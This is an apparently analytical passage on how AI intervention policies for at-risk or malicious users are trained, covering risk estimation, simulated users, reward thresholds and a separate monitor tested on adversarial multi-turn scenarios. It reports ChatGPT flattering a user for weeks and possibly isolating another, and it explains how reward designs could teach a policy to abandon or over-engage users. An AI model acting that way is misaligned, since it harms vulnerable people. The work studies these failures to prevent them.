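Suppose 1% of conversations are risky and the policy detects three signals, each five times more likely in a risky conversation than in an ordinary one. The odds of risk start at 1 to 99. If the signals are independent, each one multiplies the odds by five, so the odds become 5 to 99, then 25 to 99, then 125 to 99. These are probabilities of about 5%, 20% and 56%.

Signals in one conversation are rarely independent, because a single fact about a person tends to produce several of them. Emigration, for example, explains the phone contract, the dog and the letter. Suppose each signal appears in 50% of risky conversations and 10% of ordinary ones, which keeps the ratio at five. Suppose also that 2% of ordinary conversations are with people moving abroad, and that each signal has an 80% chance of appearing in those conversations. All three signals then occur together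 in about 1.1% of ordinary conversations, compared with 0.1% if the signals were independent.

With the emigrants included, the probability of risk given three signals is about 10% instead of 56%. Signals may also cluster among people in danger, but even if every risky conversation with any of the three signals had all of them, the probability would be only about 32%.

Classifiers also make detections depend on one another, because a classifier that misreads somebody's dry humour once will probably misread it again. The runs of detections that *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* found may therefore partly be the same mistake counted several times.

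The probability also depends on how common risky conversations are. If 5% of conversations were risky, as they might be on a service for people in distress, the same three signals would indicate about a 38% chance of risk, even with the emigrants included. A policy trained on one service could therefore intervene too rarely or too often on another.

### Asking before acting

A policy can use its belief to weigh the cost of each action. *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs* (2026) defines risk in this way, as an average over the hidden states weighted by their probabilities. Say there is a 10% chance that the woman is planning to die. Writing the letter costs 50 if she is and nothing if she is emigrating, so its expected cost is 5. Giving her a crisis number instead of the letter costs 5 if she is in danger, since it may not help, and 4 if she isn't, for an expected cost of 4.1. (All these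 costs are invented.)

Suppose the policy asks first, which adds a loss of 0.5 for the intrusion. Suppose also that 60% of people in danger would admit it and the rest would deny it, saying they were moving to Lisbon. The policy gives the crisis number to those who admit it and writes the letter for everyone else. The expected loss drops to 2.8, which is lower than for either alternative. A denial lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 4%.

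If only 20% of people in danger would admit it, a denial lowers the probability of danger only to 8%. Asking then has a loss of 4.6, which is worse than giving the number straight away. The value of the Lisbon reply therefore depends on how often people in danger would say the same thing. The man with the running club will always have an innocent answer ready, so his answer should hardly change the estimate.

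*Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) presents a system for goal-oriented conversations that makes this trade-off between gathering information and committing. The system estimates how uncertain its belief is and rates each proposed action by its long-term effect. Someone looking for a product or a booking has good reason to answer such a system truthfully, but an at-risk user may not answer truthfully, at least until there is some rapport, as in the interviews that Schmidgall and colleagues set up.

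### Waiting for evidence and acting in time

Waiting improves the evidence, but the harm may happen in the meantime. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* therefore proposes judging detectors by time-to-detect as well as by whether they detect the problem.

In *Timeliness Matters*, Alsoubai, Park and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an agent that read private Instagram conversations and repeatedly chose whether to read on or send what it had read to a classifier. The classifier then rated the conversation as high or low priority. 194 people aged 13 to 21 had donated the conversations and marked 2,760 of them as unsafe. The reward penalised sending harmless messages and, more mildly, reading on past dangerous ones.

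The classifier was right 89% of the time with whole conversations, 84% at the agent's stopping points, and 77% at random ones, so the agent had learned something about where to stop. Accuracy was only five points lower at the agent's stopping points than with whole conversations, but the share of high-risk cases that the classifier missed rose by half, from 14% to 21%.

In return, the alerts came sooner. The abstract reports that the delay fell from over two hours to about 16 minutes, but the body describes the agent as stopping around 16 hours before the risky messages and doesn't reconcile the two figures. Alsoubai and colleagues suggest choosing the model according to the intervention, with a quick, less accurate one for offers of support and a slower, more accurate one for bans.

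The agent trained only on conversations that participants had marked as unsafe. It learned when to raise an alarm in a conversation that already contained something worrying, which is easier than finding the few dangerous conversations among many ordinary ones.

Chatbots also seem to handle early distress worse than most later stages. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases of harm and ran them with four language models. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages so that the symptoms worsened stage by stage. Excluding neutral replies, the share that a judge model rated as improving the situation was 52% in the first stage of distress, 65% in the fourth, and 49% in a fifth stage that only the homicide scenarios had.

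Hindsight may explain part of the gap between the first and fourth stages. The judge received a description of the scenario that included its expected outcome, while the chatbots had only the messages so far. In one scenario, a young child calls the chatbot her secret best friend. A warm reply is much easier to fault after reading that she becomes dependent on the chatbot.

### Recorded conversations

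Alsoubai and colleagues could train on recorded conversations because their agent only read them, so its decisions had no effect on the next message. An intervention policy changes the next message, but a recording contains only what followed the old system's action.

If the old system gave a crisis number whenever somebody mentioned suicide, its records don't show what would have happened if it had asked a question instead. If it asked questions mainly in the most worrying conversations, people who were asked one will appear to have fared worse, even if the question helped them. Off-policy evaluation, which uses conversations held under an old policy to estimate how a new one would perform, can correct for some of this, but it cannot supply outcomes for an action that the old system never took.

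People also adapt to a system. Someone who has received the crisis number three times may stop mentioning suicide, and the records will then suggest they have improved even if they haven't.

Recorded conversations have the great advantage of being written by real people. But they usually don't include the outcome, and their labels can be sparse. In the Instagram data, participants gave a risk level to 3,642 of the 205,187 messages in unsafe conversations, and the researchers counted the rest as safe.

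### Chatbots that play users

A simulator can react to whatever the policy does, unlike the scenarios of Archiwaranguprok and colleagues. GPT-5 wrote all the user's messages in those scenarios in advance, so the simulated user continues to deteriorate however good the replies are. The simplest simulator is an ordinary chatbot instructed to play a user, but there is now a lot of evidence that users simulated this way behave oddly.

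Simulated users differ from real ones partly in style. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model prompted to play someone searching for information averaged 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Better prompts changed such averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones.

Simulated users also differ from people in ways that matter more for intervention. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in a customer-service benchmark that normally uses a simulator. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human users, people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0. The simulators gave all their information at once, cooperated too readily and seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake, so the assistant succeeded more often with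 them than with people. An intervention policy trained on such users would learn from conversations in which almost any question gets a full and honest answer. In the earlier example, it would be trained as if nearly everyone in danger would admit it.

Simulated patients also resemble one another too closely. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients of a stated severity and compared the results with those of real respondents who had the same total score. The real respondents varied 1.5 to 11 times more. Even quite depressed people lack some symptoms, so on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, real people with fairly high totals chose "not at all" for 10–15% of their answers, compared with 0–4.5% for the models. When instructed to portray mild depression, the models had a median score of 12, which the scale counts as moderate.

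The same thing happened in interviews. Simulated patients given only a severity label had nearly every symptom, so an interviewer that asked careful questions would score no better than one that reported every symptom as present. A policy trained on these patients could learn that asking questions is unnecessary. Giving each simulated patient a real person's symptom pattern restored half to two thirds of the variation in that pattern. This is probably the most useful practical finding here.

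Researchers more often check realism by showing conversations to clinicians. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) chose its simulated teenager after four clinicians compared candidates across ten conversations without knowing which model had written which. In *SimAI* (2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and gave the winning simulator 4.60 out of 5 for authenticity. Such ratings can identify an unrealistic patient, but they are much less likely to show that a hundred plausible patients are all the same. *VERA-MH* (2026) adds that it is unclear what clinicians should compare the chats with, since the therapy transcripts they know best don't resemble how people talk to chatbots.

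### Simulators trained on real users

A model can also learn to play users from what users have written. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real people and ChatGPT. GPT-4o first summarised each user's aim in general terms. The model then learned to predict the user's next message, rather than the assistant's, from the summary and the conversation so far. After the assistant's last reply, the correct prediction was a special marker meaning that the conversation was over, so the model also learned when to stop.

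The main model, UserLM-8b, started from a version of Llama 3 that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Starting from the finished assistant gave worse results, apparently because its helpful behavior is hard to remove. The table compares UserLM-8b with GPT-4o playing a user and, where possible, with real users.

| Measure | Real users | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o playing a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 94.0% | 94.6% | 74.4% |
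| Overlap between messages and the summary of the aim | 1.7% | 2.7% | 7.7% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 90.2% | 80.2% | 3.3% |
| Ending the conversation where the real user did (F1 score, maximum 100) | – | 63.5 | 1.4 |
| Staying in the user's role when the assistant asks for the answer | – | 94.0% | 38.9% |

UserLM-8b is clearly closer to real users on these measures. When GPT-4o was the assistant, its score on coding and maths tasks also fell from 74.6% with GPT-4o as the user to 57.4% with UserLM-8b as the user.

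Later comparisons are less favorable to UserLM-8b. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 simulators on coding and writing. UserLM-8b came closest to real users on writing, but its divergence from them was 0.411, compared with only 0.020 between two groups of real users. Mehri and colleagues also warn that their test conversations overlap with UserLM-8b's training data. In the customer-service comparison by Zhou and colleagues, UserLM-8b scored 62.0, well behind the best prompted model. Part of this gap may come from the benchmark's detailed customer instructions, since UserLM-8b learned from general summaries.

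None of these studies tested how well the simulator plays somebody in crisis, and two features of its design would matter there. The first is that it learns when to end a conversation. This is an advance, because a policy trained with a simulator that never leaves would learn that a clumsy crisis message has no consequences. But most WildChat users presumably left because they had finished, and the end marker doesn't distinguish them from people who closed the window because the reply hurt them.

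The other is the simulated user's fixed aim. Naous and colleagues count it as a success when the simulated user refuses to be diverted, which UserLM-8b did 94.7% of the time. That measure makes sense for a user who wants a song title. But an intervention with an at-risk user often succeeds by changing what the person wants to do, so a simulator with a fixed aim gives the policy little chance to learn how to bring about that change.

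### Clinicians playing patients

Clinicians can play people who change their minds, hold things back or take offence, without putting anyone in danger. They have also met many more patients than a software team has. But training may need thousands of conversations, so it usually makes more sense to use clinicians' time for testing a policy than for training it.

There is indirect evidence that people imitate patients more realistically than models do in one respect. *The Average Patient* used data from a study in which researchers told uninjured students to fake the after-effects of an injury for money. These students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. For the 17 models, the ratio was at most 0.37. But the students were only filling in a questionnaire, and a clinician who plays a suicidal patient for an hour without a script may still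 drift towards the textbook case.

### Why a policy cannot experiment on people in crisis

A reinforcement learning agent usually has to try bad actions to learn which ones are good. The agent in the Instagram study began by choosing actions at random, and its average reward rose from around −900 to between −100 and −250 over 16,000 rounds of training. Its mistakes hurt nobody because it was trained on conversations that had already ended.

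A system that chose its responses at random with live users would sometimes close the chat on a woman who had just said she was about to kill herself, or help her write her farewell letter. She can't meaningfully consent to that during a crisis. Her death would be irreversible, and the designers already have good reason to think some of the options are worse than others.

A trial would also need many people to detect a difference in rare harms. Suppose one kind of reply leads to serious harm in 1 in 1,000 crisis conversations and another in 2 in 1,000. The trial would need about 23,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Roughly two dozen more people would be seriously harmed in the group that received the worse reply.

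Randomising between two replies is defensible when clinicians consider them equally good, participants have consented and safeguards are in place. Micro-randomised trials do this repeatedly for the same person. *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (2026) offers a way to limit the options. It starts with a set of plausible models of user behaviour and allows only plans that keep the probability of staying safe above a chosen level, even under the least favourable model. The protection covers only behaviour that the set includes, and somebody has to build the set from recordings, simulators or expert judgement.

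The remaining gaps are in the conversations where mistakes do the most harm. A policy can't learn by trial whether some people who state a suicidal intention would say more if the crisis number came later, because delaying it could kill somebody. It also can't learn what the man would do with the runner's timetable without giving it to him. A simulator will predict both outcomes, but it may have learned to do so from conversations in which nobody delayed the number or handed over a timetable.

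## Writing the reward for intervening and for holding back

A simulator can predict what the woman will do after each reply, but training also requires a number for how good or bad that would be. The losses in the earlier example, for writing the letter and for giving her a crisis number, were made up. Whoever writes a reward has to choose these numbers, which determine how sure the policy must be before it intervenes.

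### The threshold

Suppose that, compared with simply answering, intervening brings a benefit B when the risk is real and a cost C when it isn't. If the probability of risk is p, the expected gain from intervening is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when p > C/(B + C), so a policy that maximises expected reward intervenes above that probability and answers normally below it. In the letter example, giving the crisis number raises the reward by 45 if the woman is in danger (a loss of 5 instead of 50) and lowers it by 4 if she isn't. The threshold is 4/49, or about 8%, so a 10% risk justifies giving the number if the only alternative is writing the letter.

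The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10%, and if B is 99 times C, it is 1%. C should include more than the awkwardness of a needless intervention, because needless interventions also teach people to ignore warnings and to stop confiding in the system, which makes later interventions less useful to those who need them. If C counted only awkwardness and a life were worth a million awkward moments, the threshold would be about one in a million, and the policy would intervene in practically every conversation.

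### Rare danger and false alarms

Most conversations are harmless, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 conversations are risky, a classifier that flags 95% of the risky ones (its sensitivity) and passes 98% of the others (its specificity) will flag 95 risky conversations and 1,998 harmless ones. Only about 4.5% of the flagged conversations are risky.

Catching every risky conversation would raise the share of flagged conversations that are truly risky to only 4.8%. Raising specificity to 99.9% would raise it to about 49%, because ordinary conversations are so numerous that they produce nearly all the errors.

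The invented rate of 1 in 1,000 is close to OpenAI's published estimate. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* quotes OpenAI as estimating that 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, or about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users. The estimate counts people rather than conversations and covers only explicit signs.

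A 4.5% risk may justify asking a question but not making a referral. The table shows the expected gain of each over answering normally, using invented values.

| Action | Benefit if the risk is real (B) | Cost if it isn't (C) | Expected gain at 4.5% risk | Expected gain at 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 4 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.13 |
| Refer | 10 | 0.5 | −0.03 | 2.65 |

Asking is best when the risk is 4.5%, and referring is best when it is 30%. With these values, referring beats answering normally once the risk passes 4.8%, but it doesn't beat asking until 6.25%. A policy with several actions therefore has to compare them with one another, not just check each against its own threshold.

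A small change in the base rate can also change the best action. If 0.15% of conversations were risky instead of 0.1%, a flag from the same classifier would mean a risk of about 6.7%, and the policy should refer everyone it flags instead of asking them a question.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* recommends a similar ladder for sessions whose risk score crosses a threshold. The system first warns the user and asks about their intent, then adds friction such as extra confirmations, then switches to a more cautious model, and ends the session only if the risk persists. That order makes sense for the man with the running club, but it leaves out how ending the session would affect an at-risk user.

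### What a question is worth

A question does little good by itself. Its benefit comes from the better reply it makes possible, so the reward has to look ahead. Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, trained a policy of this kind to correct health misinformation. At each turn, the policy either asks the user a question or gives its final correction. A correction earns its quality score. A question earns the expected quality of the eventual correction, minus a price c × n, where n is the number of questions so far. The policy should therefore ask only when

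expected later quality − quality now > c × n

The price rises with each question, so a third question has to promise a bigger improvement than the first.

GPT-4o-mini simulated users who differed in health knowledge and in how firmly they held the false belief. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model on the main dataset, quality was 0.57 for a method that asked no questions, 0.71 for one that always asked a fixed set, and 0.72 for the trained policy. The trained policy took 3.6 turns instead of five. A simpler method based on the model's confidence scored 0.69 in 1.3 turns, but on a second dataset it scored 0.60, compared with 0.72 for the trained policy.

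The quality score averaged how well the reply suited the user, how clear its evidence was and how practical its advice was, but it did not include factual accuracy. On a third dataset, the trained policy made fewer factual errors than the fixed questions with Llama (0.08 against 0.13) but many more with Gemma (0.14 against 0.01). Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples had already raised Gemma's figure to 0.09, so the reward didn't cause all of the increase, but it didn't penalize factual errors either.

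### What intervening would change

The threshold formula treats B as a constant, but a referral helps only someone who might use it. Two people in equal danger have the same p, even if one would call the crisis line tonight and the other has already declined the number three times. A referral would help the second person much less.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much this matters for AI agents doing simulated household tasks. They replayed each task to a chosen point and tried three actions from there: carrying on, handing over to an expert and quitting. When a model estimated the chance of failure at above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. In many cases where quitting was best, the expert couldn't have rescued the task either.

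Recalibrating the risk score doesn't solve this. Recalibration adjusts scores so that, for example, events rated at 70% happen 70% of the time. But it keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't separate two cases that have the same score but need different actions. Zhang and colleagues cut one score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, and the decisions based on it didn't improve.

Training the model to predict the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure worked much better, reducing the average shortfall against the best available action from 0.51 to 0.09. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the helper, a controller trained on the outcomes of the different actions handed over on 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%. A controller triggered by predicted failure handed over on 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks, one of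 them a set of maths problems, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer.

The same approach would suit an intervention policy, but its training labels came from trying every action from the same starting point, which is possible in conversations only with simulated users.

### Penalties for needless interventions

Researchers can test the effect of a penalty by retraining the same system with a different penalty value. In *Pulse*, Zhuang, Liang and Ren (2026) did this with a memory agent that watches another agent carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. The memory agent can stay silent, add a note or interrupt an action that conflicts with the user's known preferences. A correct choice earned 1. Changing the reward for a wrong interruption from 0 to −1 reduced the number of interruptions from 557 to 346 and raised the share that were right from 68.4% to 81.2%.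 Task completion also improved, from 69.2% to 71.9% on one benchmark.

Those percentages imply that correct interruptions also fell, from about 381 to 281. Some of the roughly 100 lost interruptions may have become unnecessary because the agent had added a note earlier. But the agent had little incentive to keep interrupting when it should, since wrongly staying silent still earned a reward of 0.

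The threshold formula shows how sure the agent must be before interrupting under such a reward. When an interruption is needed, interrupting earns 1 and silence earns 0, so B is 1. When it isn't needed, silence earns 1 and interrupting earns −1, so C is 2. Ignoring notes, the agent should interrupt only when it is more than two-thirds sure. That threshold is reasonable for hotel bookings, but a policy with the same reward would carry on as normal with someone it judged 60% likely to be suicidal.

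A reward's implied threshold doesn't fully determine what the trained policy does. In *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026), a model learned when to speak in a simulated group chat. It earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, with a further penalty of λ for speaking out of turn. With λ at 0.5, and ignoring some smaller bonuses, the model should speak only when the chance that a contribution is needed is above 56%, which is slightly cautious. But reinforcement learning made it much more talkative than the fine-tuned model it started from. The share of needed contributions it missed fell from 52.1% to 18.6%, while the share of other turns in which it spoke rose from 4.4% to 22.7%.

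One reason is that half of the training examples called for speaking, compared with 13% in the test. Nama and colleagues used this mixture because the model otherwise learned to always stay silent. Silence was usually correct, and if every attempt at a turn is silent, GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce. The reported rates imply that nearly two-thirds of the trained model's contributions in the test were unwanted. Raising λ didn't reliably help, as the rate of speaking out of turn was 19.5% with λ at 0.25, 22.7% at 0.5 and 21.4% at 1.

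The mismatch is much larger for an intervention policy. If half of its training conversations are risky and it gives a new conversation a 50% chance of being risky, the true chance on a service where 1 conversation in 1,000 is risky would be 0.1%. Without a correction, the policy will intervene far too often. The designer can correct for this after training by adjusting the probability or the threshold, and Nama and colleagues suggest setting the threshold on separate data.

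A cap on interventions removes the need to set a penalty for each one. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) limits the average share of chess moves at which an AI may overrule the human player. The policy is then trained to intervene where it helps most within that limit. This works well when the need for help is steady, but a cap of 1% on 100,000 conversations allows 1,000 interventions whether 100 people are in danger or 2,000.

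### Sums, products and constraints

A reward usually has to combine several aims, most often helpfulness and safety. The table shows invented ratings from a judge model for three replies to the man who asks when the club member runs. The weighted sum weights helpfulness at 0.6 and safety at 0.4. The constraint rules out any reply with a safety score below 0.8, then ranks the rest by helpfulness.

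| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the mornings she runs | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.20 | Ruled out |
| Explain how to join a group run | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Refuse and say no more | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.1 |

The weighted sum ranks the timetable first because enough helpfulness can make up for any lack of safety. Raising the safety weight to between about 0.42 and 0.8 corrects this by ranking the group run first, but any higher weight ranks the bare refusal first. The range would be different for other replies.

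When the reward multiplies the scores for the two aims, a low score on either one lowers the result. OpenAI used a reward of this kind to train GPT-5's safe completions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) defines it as helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A severe violation gets a safety score of 0, so the reward is 0 however helpful the reply is. A reply can also count as helpful if it offers a constructive alternative, so the advice about group runs could earn a high score even though the man didn't ask for it.

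Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI compared this reward with refusal training in two otherwise matched models, using about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. The model trained with this reward was safer on requests that could be innocent or harmful, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe replies were also more helpful. But the reward was based only on the prompt and the final reply, so it doesn't depend on what the user does afterwards.

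Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores still allows trade-offs unless safety is zero. A fully helpful reply with a safety score of 0.5 gets the same reward as a fully safe reply that is half as helpful. A hard constraint prevents this trade-off, but it makes the reward jump at the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, a reply rated 0.79 for safety gets nothing and one rated 0.81 gets the full reward, although a judge model could easily give either score to the same reply. Early in training, when every attempt may fail the constraint, the policy also gets no signal about which attempt came closest to passing.

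### SafeCtrl-RL

Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, combine a product with a constraint. When their system receives a harmful request, a chatbot drafts a reply and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scores it. If the score is too low, a learned policy chooses one of eleven ways to revise the chatbot's instructions, such as including all the earlier drafts and their scores or only a summary of them, and the chatbot tries again. The trajectory is a series of drafts of one reply, and Orme and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work.

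If q is the quality score and s the safety score, both between 0 and 1, the reward is

r = q⁶ × s⁴

A gate then sets the reward to zero if any critical safety score, such as the one for violent content, falls below a threshold (for example, 0.8).

Because of the high powers, only nearly perfect replies score well. The powers also give quality more weight than safety. A fall in quality from 1 to 0.9 cuts the reward to 0.53, while the same fall in safety cuts it only to 0.66. The reward therefore depends heavily on the gate to penalise unsafe replies. Without the gate, a perfectly written reply with a safety score of 0.7 would get a reward of 0.24, more than the 0.18 for a perfectly safe reply with a quality score of 0.75. If the first reply lost safety points in a critical category, the gate reduces its reward to zero.

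The researchers tested the system on four small models, two of them uncensored, with 600 harmful prompts. The average score was 0.305 without safeguards, 0.807 with the best fixed strategy, which always included the full history of drafts, and 0.818 with the learned policy. Revising drafts in response to a judge clearly raises the score, but learning which revision to use added only 0.011 over the best fixed strategy.

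That margin is too small to be strong evidence for the learned system. The fixed strategy scored higher on two of the four models. In a second experiment with another sample of prompts, the learned system's scores on individual models differed from those in the main test by 0.07 to 0.11, several times the margin. Orme and colleagues also chose the powers in the reward using BlackSheep, one of the four test models. Learning has a clearer advantage in speed, since the policy needed about 3.7 drafts and most fixed strategies needed 4.5 to 5.2.

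The test score is the training reward, computed without the gate. The same judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was used to train the policy, decide when a draft was good enough and grade the final replies. The rise to 0.818 shows that the system can write replies this judge rates highly, but a different judge or a human reader might rate them lower. Orme and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one evaluator leaves this open.

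### Credit and blame across a conversation

SafeCtrl-RL gets a score for each draft, but in a conversation the harm or benefit may appear long after the reply that caused it. If a woman admits at turn twelve that she has been planning to die, the question at turn eleven may have prompted the admission, or a kind reply at turn three may have given her a reason to answer. Working out which action should be rewarded is called **credit assignment**.

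Learning from a reward for a whole conversation used to be harder, because many dialogue systems treated every word as an action. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2020) note that their model could choose among 20,000 words at each step, and that spreading the reward over individual words made learning difficult. They added a level of control that treats each utterance as one decision. An intervention policy that chooses among actions such as asking and referring has an even easier task, with perhaps eight options per turn.

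Saleh and colleagues' rewards also show how crude a score can be. They gave a chatbot credit for any reply that contained a question word and a question mark. In one of their examples, this bot asks what the user does for fun, the user says they read books, and the bot then asks what they like to do in their life. Another bot, rewarded for low toxicity, answers an insult with "you're cute" in their example.

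The simplest way to assign credit is to give every action in a conversation the same final score. One dangerous reply then lowers the scores of several good ones, and training needs many conversations for these errors to average out. Branching is more precise because it compares different actions at the same turn, as Guo and colleagues do with their monitor's advice. The result of each branch still depends partly on chance. When Zhang and colleagues ran their branches five times instead of once, the best action changed in 4.2% of cases in one simulated environment and 8.3% in another. Conversations with simulated users probably vary more than household tasks do.

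The discount factor γ limits how much a harm counts against decisions made many turns earlier. With γ at 0.9, a harm 20 turns ahead keeps 12% of its weight (0.9²⁰). At 0.99, it keeps 82%.

A high γ makes training noisier, because it also gives the policy's actions credit and blame for many later events they didn't affect. If every later turn adds the same amount of unrelated noise, the total noise in a very long conversation is about three times as large at γ = 0.99 as at γ = 0.9. Training then needs many more conversations to detect the effect of one reply.

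The discount also applies per turn, regardless of how much time passes. Twenty turns could be ten minutes of typing or several days. Allan Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT ran for three weeks. Even with γ at 0.99, a harm 500 turns ahead keeps less than 1% of its weight.

### What an ended conversation is worth

Reinforcement learning usually assigns no further reward or penalty after a trajectory ends, so leaving a conversation scores higher whenever the expected return from staying is negative. Suppose each turn of a risky conversation carries a penalty of 1, and staying with the woman for five more turns gives a 60% chance that she accepts help, which is worth 4. Staying has an expected return of −5 + 2.4, or −2.6, and ending the chat has a return of 0. The policy will learn to end the chat, although the woman is in just as much danger afterward.

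The remedy is to give ending a conversation its own value, which estimates what happens next. This value has to depend on the conversation. If abandoning the woman has a value of −6, staying becomes the better choice. For the man with the running club, the value should be much closer to zero but not positive, since he can carry on with another chatbot.

Zhang and colleagues gave quitting an explicit value of zero. This makes sense for their household tasks, where abandoning a task harms nobody and saves further steps. Using the same value in a policy for conversations with people in crisis would be a serious mistake.

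A simulator's turn limit raises the same problem. If training stops every conversation after ten turns and counts any later reward as zero, a reply that causes harm at turn eleven receives no penalty for it. The designer can add an estimate of the remaining value at the cut-off, but that estimate has to come from longer conversations.

Turning the penalty into a bonus creates the opposite fault. If every safe turn earns 1, the policy gains by keeping the user talking, which is especially bad for someone dependent on the chatbot. Averaging the score over the turns removes that incentive, but the policy can then keep a high average by ending the chat after one good reply. Scoring the outcome once, including what is likely to happen after the chat, avoids both faults but makes it harder to tell which reply led to the outcome.

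### Who supplies the scores

Judge models supply most of the scores because training needs so many. Nama and colleagues generated 128,000 attempts in each training run. SafeCtrl-RL's judge took about 20 seconds per call. At that speed, scoring that many attempts one at a time would take about 30 days, but many copies of the judge running at once could finish in hours. A clinician who spent five minutes on each attempt would need more than five years of full-time work. Judge models also have blind spots, and training repeats the resulting scoring errors thousands of times.

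Clinicians can notice dangers that a judge's instructions don't mention, so it makes sense to have them write those instructions, score a few hundred conversations and check where the judge's scores differ from theirs. But clinicians disagree with one another, as they did over Weilnhammer and colleagues' conversations, so a reliable score needs several clinicians for each conversation, which costs several times as much as using one.

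User ratings are immediate and easy to collect, but they measure how users feel about a reply, often before they know whether it helped. Brooks would presumably have rated ChatGPT's praise of his mathematics highly for most of the three weeks, and the man with the running club would give the timetable the highest rating. Somebody in crisis may close the window without rating anything.

Later outcomes best reflect the policy's purpose, but they are the hardest to get. NPR describes the death of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her family or therapist. ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line, and a reward for giving the number would have counted that reply as a success, though it is unclear whether she ever contacted the line. Her mother believes the chatbot also kept her from opening up to people who could have helped. If so, the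 harm built up over months, and no score for a single conversation would have included it.

A company could ask users for permission to check on them a week later. But if 100 in 100,000 conversations are risky and a tenth of the users in those conversations reply, the company gets only ten answers. Users who have died can't reply, so the follow-up would miss those outcomes.

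## Training a separate monitor to steer malicious conversations

Guo and colleagues trained a monitor, TrajSafe, for users like the man with the running club. It advises the assistant and sends nothing to the user.

Training involves three language models: a simulated user, a monitor and an assistant. The user model has a goal labeled benign or malicious. It reasons privately about its next move and writes a message. The monitor responds with some reasoning, its advice (if any) and an explanation, and the assistant replies with the advice in its context. Only the monitor's weights change during training, while the user model and the assistant are frozen.

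The monitor is a version of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The assistant in training was smaller, with about a billion parameters. Because the monitor works only through text, an operator can attach it to a much larger assistant or to one whose weights are secret.

The advice follows a list of twelve actions in five families.

| Family | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Engage | Answer as normal, or answer and add a caveat |
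| Probe | Ask what the request means, what the user's role or authorisation is, or where the conversation is heading |
| Shape | Answer in general terms, answer only in part, or explain the risk instead of the method |
| Divert | Suggest a safer goal, pass the request to a specialist, or refuse and offer related help |
| Hard refuse | Refuse briefly and offer nothing else |

Only answering as normal counts as silence. Adding a caveat counts as an intervention, and so does a flat refusal.

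### The HarmAmp benchmark

The training and test scenarios come from HarmAmp, a benchmark that Guo and colleagues built from existing collections of single requests. The malicious requests come from HarmBench and Hex-Phi, and the benign ones from OR-Bench, which collects harmless requests that look risky. Claude Sonnet 4.5 screened the malicious requests, keeping only tasks that needed several stages, required more help than a web search would give, and ended in something usable, such as a working document, instead of general information.

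Claude rewrote requests that failed the screening where possible, but a quarter of the malicious requests could not be fixed. The benchmark has 446 benign scenarios and 432 malicious ones. Of the malicious scenarios, 242 are rewrites, so Claude partly shaped how more than half of them depict serious misuse, although the researchers checked the results.

Claude then turned each scenario into a plan of about four steps, with a persona and a goal for the user. In 63.7% of the plans, the user lacks knowledge and the assistant supplies it. In 23.1%, the assistant turns information about a particular target into something the user can act on, as the man wants it to do with the runner's posts. In the other 13.2%, the user already has a working method and wants to use it on a larger scale.

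### The warm start and the branches

Ordinary chatbots tend to break character when they play a malicious user, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the user model on 397 adversarial conversations before reinforcement learning. The same model also plays the benign users in training, so those users may be oddly pushy.

The monitor also had a warm start, learning its output format and list of actions from example conversations based on 50 malicious and 50 benign scenarios. Some actions are rare in simulated conversations, so the researchers kept every decision to stay silent and replaced every other decision with a random choice among the eleven interventions. Only one of the eleven is a flat refusal, so the monitor began reinforcement learning already tending to give milder advice.

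Reinforcement learning used another 250 malicious and 250 benign scenarios. Each conversation branched at every turn, with a different piece of advice for each of the two branches. Five turns would produce 32 conversations, but the researchers kept at most 16. The branches shared their early turns, so the user model needed to write only 31 messages, compared with 80 for 16 separate conversations.

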